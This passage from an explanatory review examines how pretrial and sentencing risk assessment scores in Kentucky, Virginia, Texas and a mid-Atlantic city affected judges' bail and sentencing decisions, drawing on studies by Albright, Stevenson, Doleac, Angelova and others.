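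Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county, before and after the programme began there. Anything else that affected both groups equally, such as a busier court, would not change the difference between them. Stevenson had no such comparison group, because HB 463 applied to the whole state at once.

Before the programme, judges granted release on recognizance to only 20 percent of eligible defendants, even though they faced minor charges and had low scores. The programme raised the rate by 50 points. About 30 of those points came from replacing unsecured bail, which a defendant owes only after breaking the terms of release. Stevenson's measure already counts unsecured bail as non-financial, so the 50-point rise is not directly comparable with the 13-point rise after HB 463. The fall in money bail is more comparable, at about 21 points among eligible defendants.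 Since they made up about a fifth of cases, this amounts to roughly 4 of every 100 defendants statewide.

The eligible group's total time in jail before trial fell by more than 40 percent, although three-quarters of the group had already been getting out within a day. The rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rearrest rate rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small for Albright to distinguish from chance. For each additional missed court appearance, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail.

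Albright also separated the effects of removing the two kinds of bail. Replacing unsecured bail got people out faster and had little effect on their conduct. When money bail ended, 47 percent of the defendants who no longer had to pay left jail within a day when they would otherwise have been held longer, usually over a bill of a few hundred dollars. But 12 percent of those who would have come to court under money bail now missed a date. That supports the idea that having money at stake gets some people to court, and it may explain part of the rise in failures to appear after HB 463. The evidence on rearrests was less certain, but Albright estimated that ending money bail spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest.

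These results show that a binding rule can keep low-risk people out of jail in a state where a recommendation had little effect. They come from people with minor charges and low scores, so they don't show what would happen if Kentucky automatically released every moderate-risk defendant.

### Kentucky's present practice

The Kentucky Supreme Court has continued to adjust the programme. It expanded automatic release on 14 April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19, and the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020) argued that the results justified making the expansion permanent. The centre campaigns for bail reform, and results from that period are a poor guide to normal years because the pandemic disrupted both crime and the courts. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders* lists further amended orders for the programme in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

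The programme, now called Pre-Arraignment Release, covers low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors and certain Class D felonies, the least serious kind. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 23 24 Statewide*, defendants may be ineligible if they have missed court before or broken a condition of release. Pretrial staff also text people reminders of their court dates.

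A judge still decides on bail for everyone else. Darcy (2026) explains in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* that the state still uses the PSA and that the judge receives the police citation, the defendant's criminal history, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation. In 2011, officers told judges the risk level but not the score. Judges can still require money bail.

In 2018 judges set money bail in 57 percent of the cases that the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy counted, which excluded automatic releases. Only 39 percent of the money bail cases led to release before trial. Charities can post bail for some of the people who remain in jail, but the Safer Kentucky Act, the subject of *Justice on a Budget*, limits charitable bail to $5,000. When Campbell later missed a court date, the Kentucky Bail Project posted $1,500 for his release. Under the act, it could not now post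 the $15,000 that the judge originally required.

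## Why judges departed from the scores

Kentucky's judges set aside most of the recommendations that came with HB 463, but the recommendations still changed many decisions. Albright measured how many by comparing defendants whose scores were almost the same. From 8 June 2011, the law recommended non-financial release for a defendant with 13 points, the top of the moderate range, but made no recommendation for a defendant with 14.

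### The line between 13 and 14 points

Albright used more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the score sheet did not change. She left out minor offences for which, under HB 463, police were to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed at the same time as the recommendations.

After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get non-financial release than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the line and "high" for those above it, and defendants with a score of 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one and got 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted non-financial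 release in only 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

The subtraction assumes that judges heard the risk level as often before the law as after it, but officers did not have to mention the level until June 2011. To estimate how often judges had used it, Albright examined the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

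| Gap in non-financial release | Before HB 463 | After HB 463 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The earlier gap at the lower line was 80 percent of the later one (7.9 ÷ 9.9), so Albright infers that judges had been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. In the other 20 percent, the label was new to them and may have contributed to the 6.2 points. The label's effect at the upper line would be largest, at 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), if felony convictions explained none of the earlier gap. Subtracting a fifth of that, about 1.6 points, from 6.2 leaves 4.6 points, an increase of roughly 30 percent. Albright therefore puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line. The 50 percent figure in McKay's article comes from an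 earlier version of the paper.

That range accounts for the label's effect but not for chance. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and few defendants scored as high as 14, so the 6.5-point gap is a rough figure. Her calculation also assumes that once judges who had ignored the risk level had to hear it, they reacted to it as their colleagues did.

A simpler check supports her conclusion. About 7 percent of cases involved a misdemeanor arrest and a score of zero. Even without a label, a judge could tell from a short phone call that these defendants were low risk. Their rate of non-financial release still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

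A recommendation can have a large effect even if judges usually override it. For defendants with exactly 13 points, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the share released without having to pay from 18 percent to about 28 percent. Judges would still have required money or ordered detention for roughly seven in ten.

### Blame for a bad release

Judges already knew the risk level, so a recommendation that only repeated it should have made no difference. Albright infers that the recommendation reduced the penalty for a mistake, because a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if the defendant later committed a crime.

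Her model shows how this could work. The judge in the earlier example required money bail from anyone whose risk was above 2.5 percent. If a recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, that threshold doubles to 5 percent. The judge then releases more people without money bail, even though his or her opinion of each defendant hasn't changed. The judge still overrides the recommendation for anyone above the new threshold.

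Albright observed judges' decisions but not their motives, so she can only infer that blame influenced them. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because they had to give a reason, however short, for overriding it. Her direct examples of blame are anecdotes. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment.

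Elections provide stronger evidence that public scrutiny matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Fear of blame explains this better than greater trust in the tool, since judges have no obvious reason to trust its predictions more for a few weeks before an election. This suggests that a recommendation to detain can make judges stricter, just as a recommendation to release can make them more lenient.

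### Black and white defendants with the same score

In a March 2024 version of her paper, Albright also found that the recommendations raised the rate of non-financial release by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, the two groups' rates were nearly the same, at 31 and 30 percent.

Differences in risk scores explain only part of the new gap. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, so more of them were high risk and had no recommendation. If judges had followed every recommendation, the difference in scores would have produced a gap of 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3 points. A gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores, if the scores were low enough for a recommendation. Albright did not include this analysis in the April 2025 version, so it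 is less settled than her main result.

Albright's finding can be consistent with Stevenson's finding that racial disparities within counties stayed about the same. Stevenson looked at release within counties, and the racial gap in release can stay level while the gap in bail type grows. Albright also compared people with the same score across the whole state, and two such people could face judges who responded to the law very differently.

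When Albright allowed for those differences between judges, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75 percent, from 8 points to about 2, too small to distinguish from chance. Allowing for differences between counties gave a similar result. Her finding and Stevenson's are therefore largely compatible. A black defendant was less likely than a white defendant with the same score to benefit from the law, mostly because judges who saw more black defendants changed their practice less.

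Judges' response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 percentage points in the black share of their defendants. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may feel less protected from criticism when they are lenient. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about urban courts could be responsible.

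### Whether overrides improve decisions

The usual argument for letting judges override a tool is that they know things the tool doesn't consider. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

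Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. Because most recommendations were to release, there were about 10 harsh overrides and 9 lenient ones in every 100 cases. Kentucky's judges were far stricter than their recommendations, but these judges departed in both directions. Fear of blame cannot fully explain the overrides, because a judge who cared only about avoiding blame would rarely release someone the tool rated too risky.

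Some departures started before the case reached the judge. The city's pretrial officers suggested overriding the tool in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnography of pretrial officers, Riley (2024) attributes their overrides to a mix of personal, professional and organisational dynamics.

To evaluate the overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose three judges see similar groups of defendants with low scores and release 80, 90 and 98 percent of them. A researcher can plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released, then extend the line to estimate the rate if a judge released everyone.

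Angelova and colleagues repeated this at many score cutoffs and compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. This kept them from mistaking a judge's leniency for a lack of skill.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10 percent, only about six of the 62 judges, did better than the tool, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. A court therefore could not use these results to decide whose overrides to allow.

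The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

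After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people in other cases. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. It could equally be a reaction to the prospect of blame, and the two are hard to separate because either would make a judge stricter.

### Young offenders in Virginia

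Comparing judges with a tool is fair only if both have the same aim. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Sentencing judges can also consider how much punishment a person deserves.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the sentencing tool that Virginia adopted in 2002. The Washington Informer reports that they examined tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004. The tool influenced judges. Non-violent offenders who barely qualified to be recommended for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

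Even so, fewer than half of the people with that recommendation received an alternative. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, which left total incarceration for non-violent offenders unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges departed from the scores partly because they have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, while the tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of their study (2024), they calculate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened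 sentences for the young. Whether these overrides were mistakes therefore depends on how much weight a court should give to youth, which better predictions cannot determine.

Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges deciding bail are also reluctant to jail young people. If so, earlier researchers overstated judges' prediction errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they looked at age groups separately, which suggests that this reluctance is not the main explanation there.

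The results on race are also mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, most of the racial difference arose because some judges responded less than others. If judges followed the scores more closely, the racial gap might therefore narrow in Kentucky but widen in Virginia.

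Virginia designed a separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. The tool could not recommend shorter sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. They are less sure of this than of their other findings.

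### How long the effects last

Travis County, Texas, adopted risk assessment overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare defendants from just before and just after the change. Non-financial release rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. These are relative changes, so if 40 of every 100 defendants had previously stayed in jail, 3 or 4 fewer would have stayed after the change. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

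The rise in non-financial release and the fall in detention lasted no more than two months. In Kentucky, more than half of the initial gain disappeared over several years, and Virginia's judges also appeared to use their scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac took the decline in Virginia as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Another possible reason is that judges feel less protected by a recommendation after they have released someone who went on to commit a serious crime. The reaction of the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

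Comparisons of courts before and after a reform always leave doubt about what else changed. A randomised trial avoids this because chance determines whether the judge sees the score in each case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the PSA, the tool Kentucky adopted in 2013, this way. They argued that researchers had paid much attention to bias in algorithmic recommendations but had overlooked whether the recommendations help people make better decisions. Such a trial measures the combined effect of everything the judge receives. To separate the effects of the prediction and the recommendation, as Albright tried to do, a court would have to randomise each independently.

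*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research from five fields, describes the effect of these tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". That reasonably summarizes the overall results in Virginia and Texas. It can also be reconciled with Albright's proportional increase of 30 to 40 percent, which is only about 5 or 6 more people in every 100 near one cutoff.

### What judges say about the scores

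For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from surrounding institutions. Esthappan argues that a score can make a decision look more legitimate, but that errors in the scores can undermine a judge who relies on them. Judges therefore have a reason to cite a score when it supports their decision and to play it down when it does not.

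Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed in Virginia said that a bad release is worse for a judge than an unnecessary detention. Albright's model includes the same assumption.

Interviews are good evidence of how judges understand their work, and court records contain little about that. Interviews cannot establish how often a score changed a decision, because judges do not know for certain what they would have done without it. Judges may also be unaware of their own biases, or unwilling to tell a researcher that they worry about headlines. The 27 people who agreed to talk may not be typical of their colleagues, and are even less likely to be typical of judges in small rural courts like many of Kentucky's.

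Angelova and colleagues compared judges' survey answers with court records, and the two matched in important respects. For example, the stronger judges said they paid more attention to mental health and substance abuse, and the records showed that they more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release.
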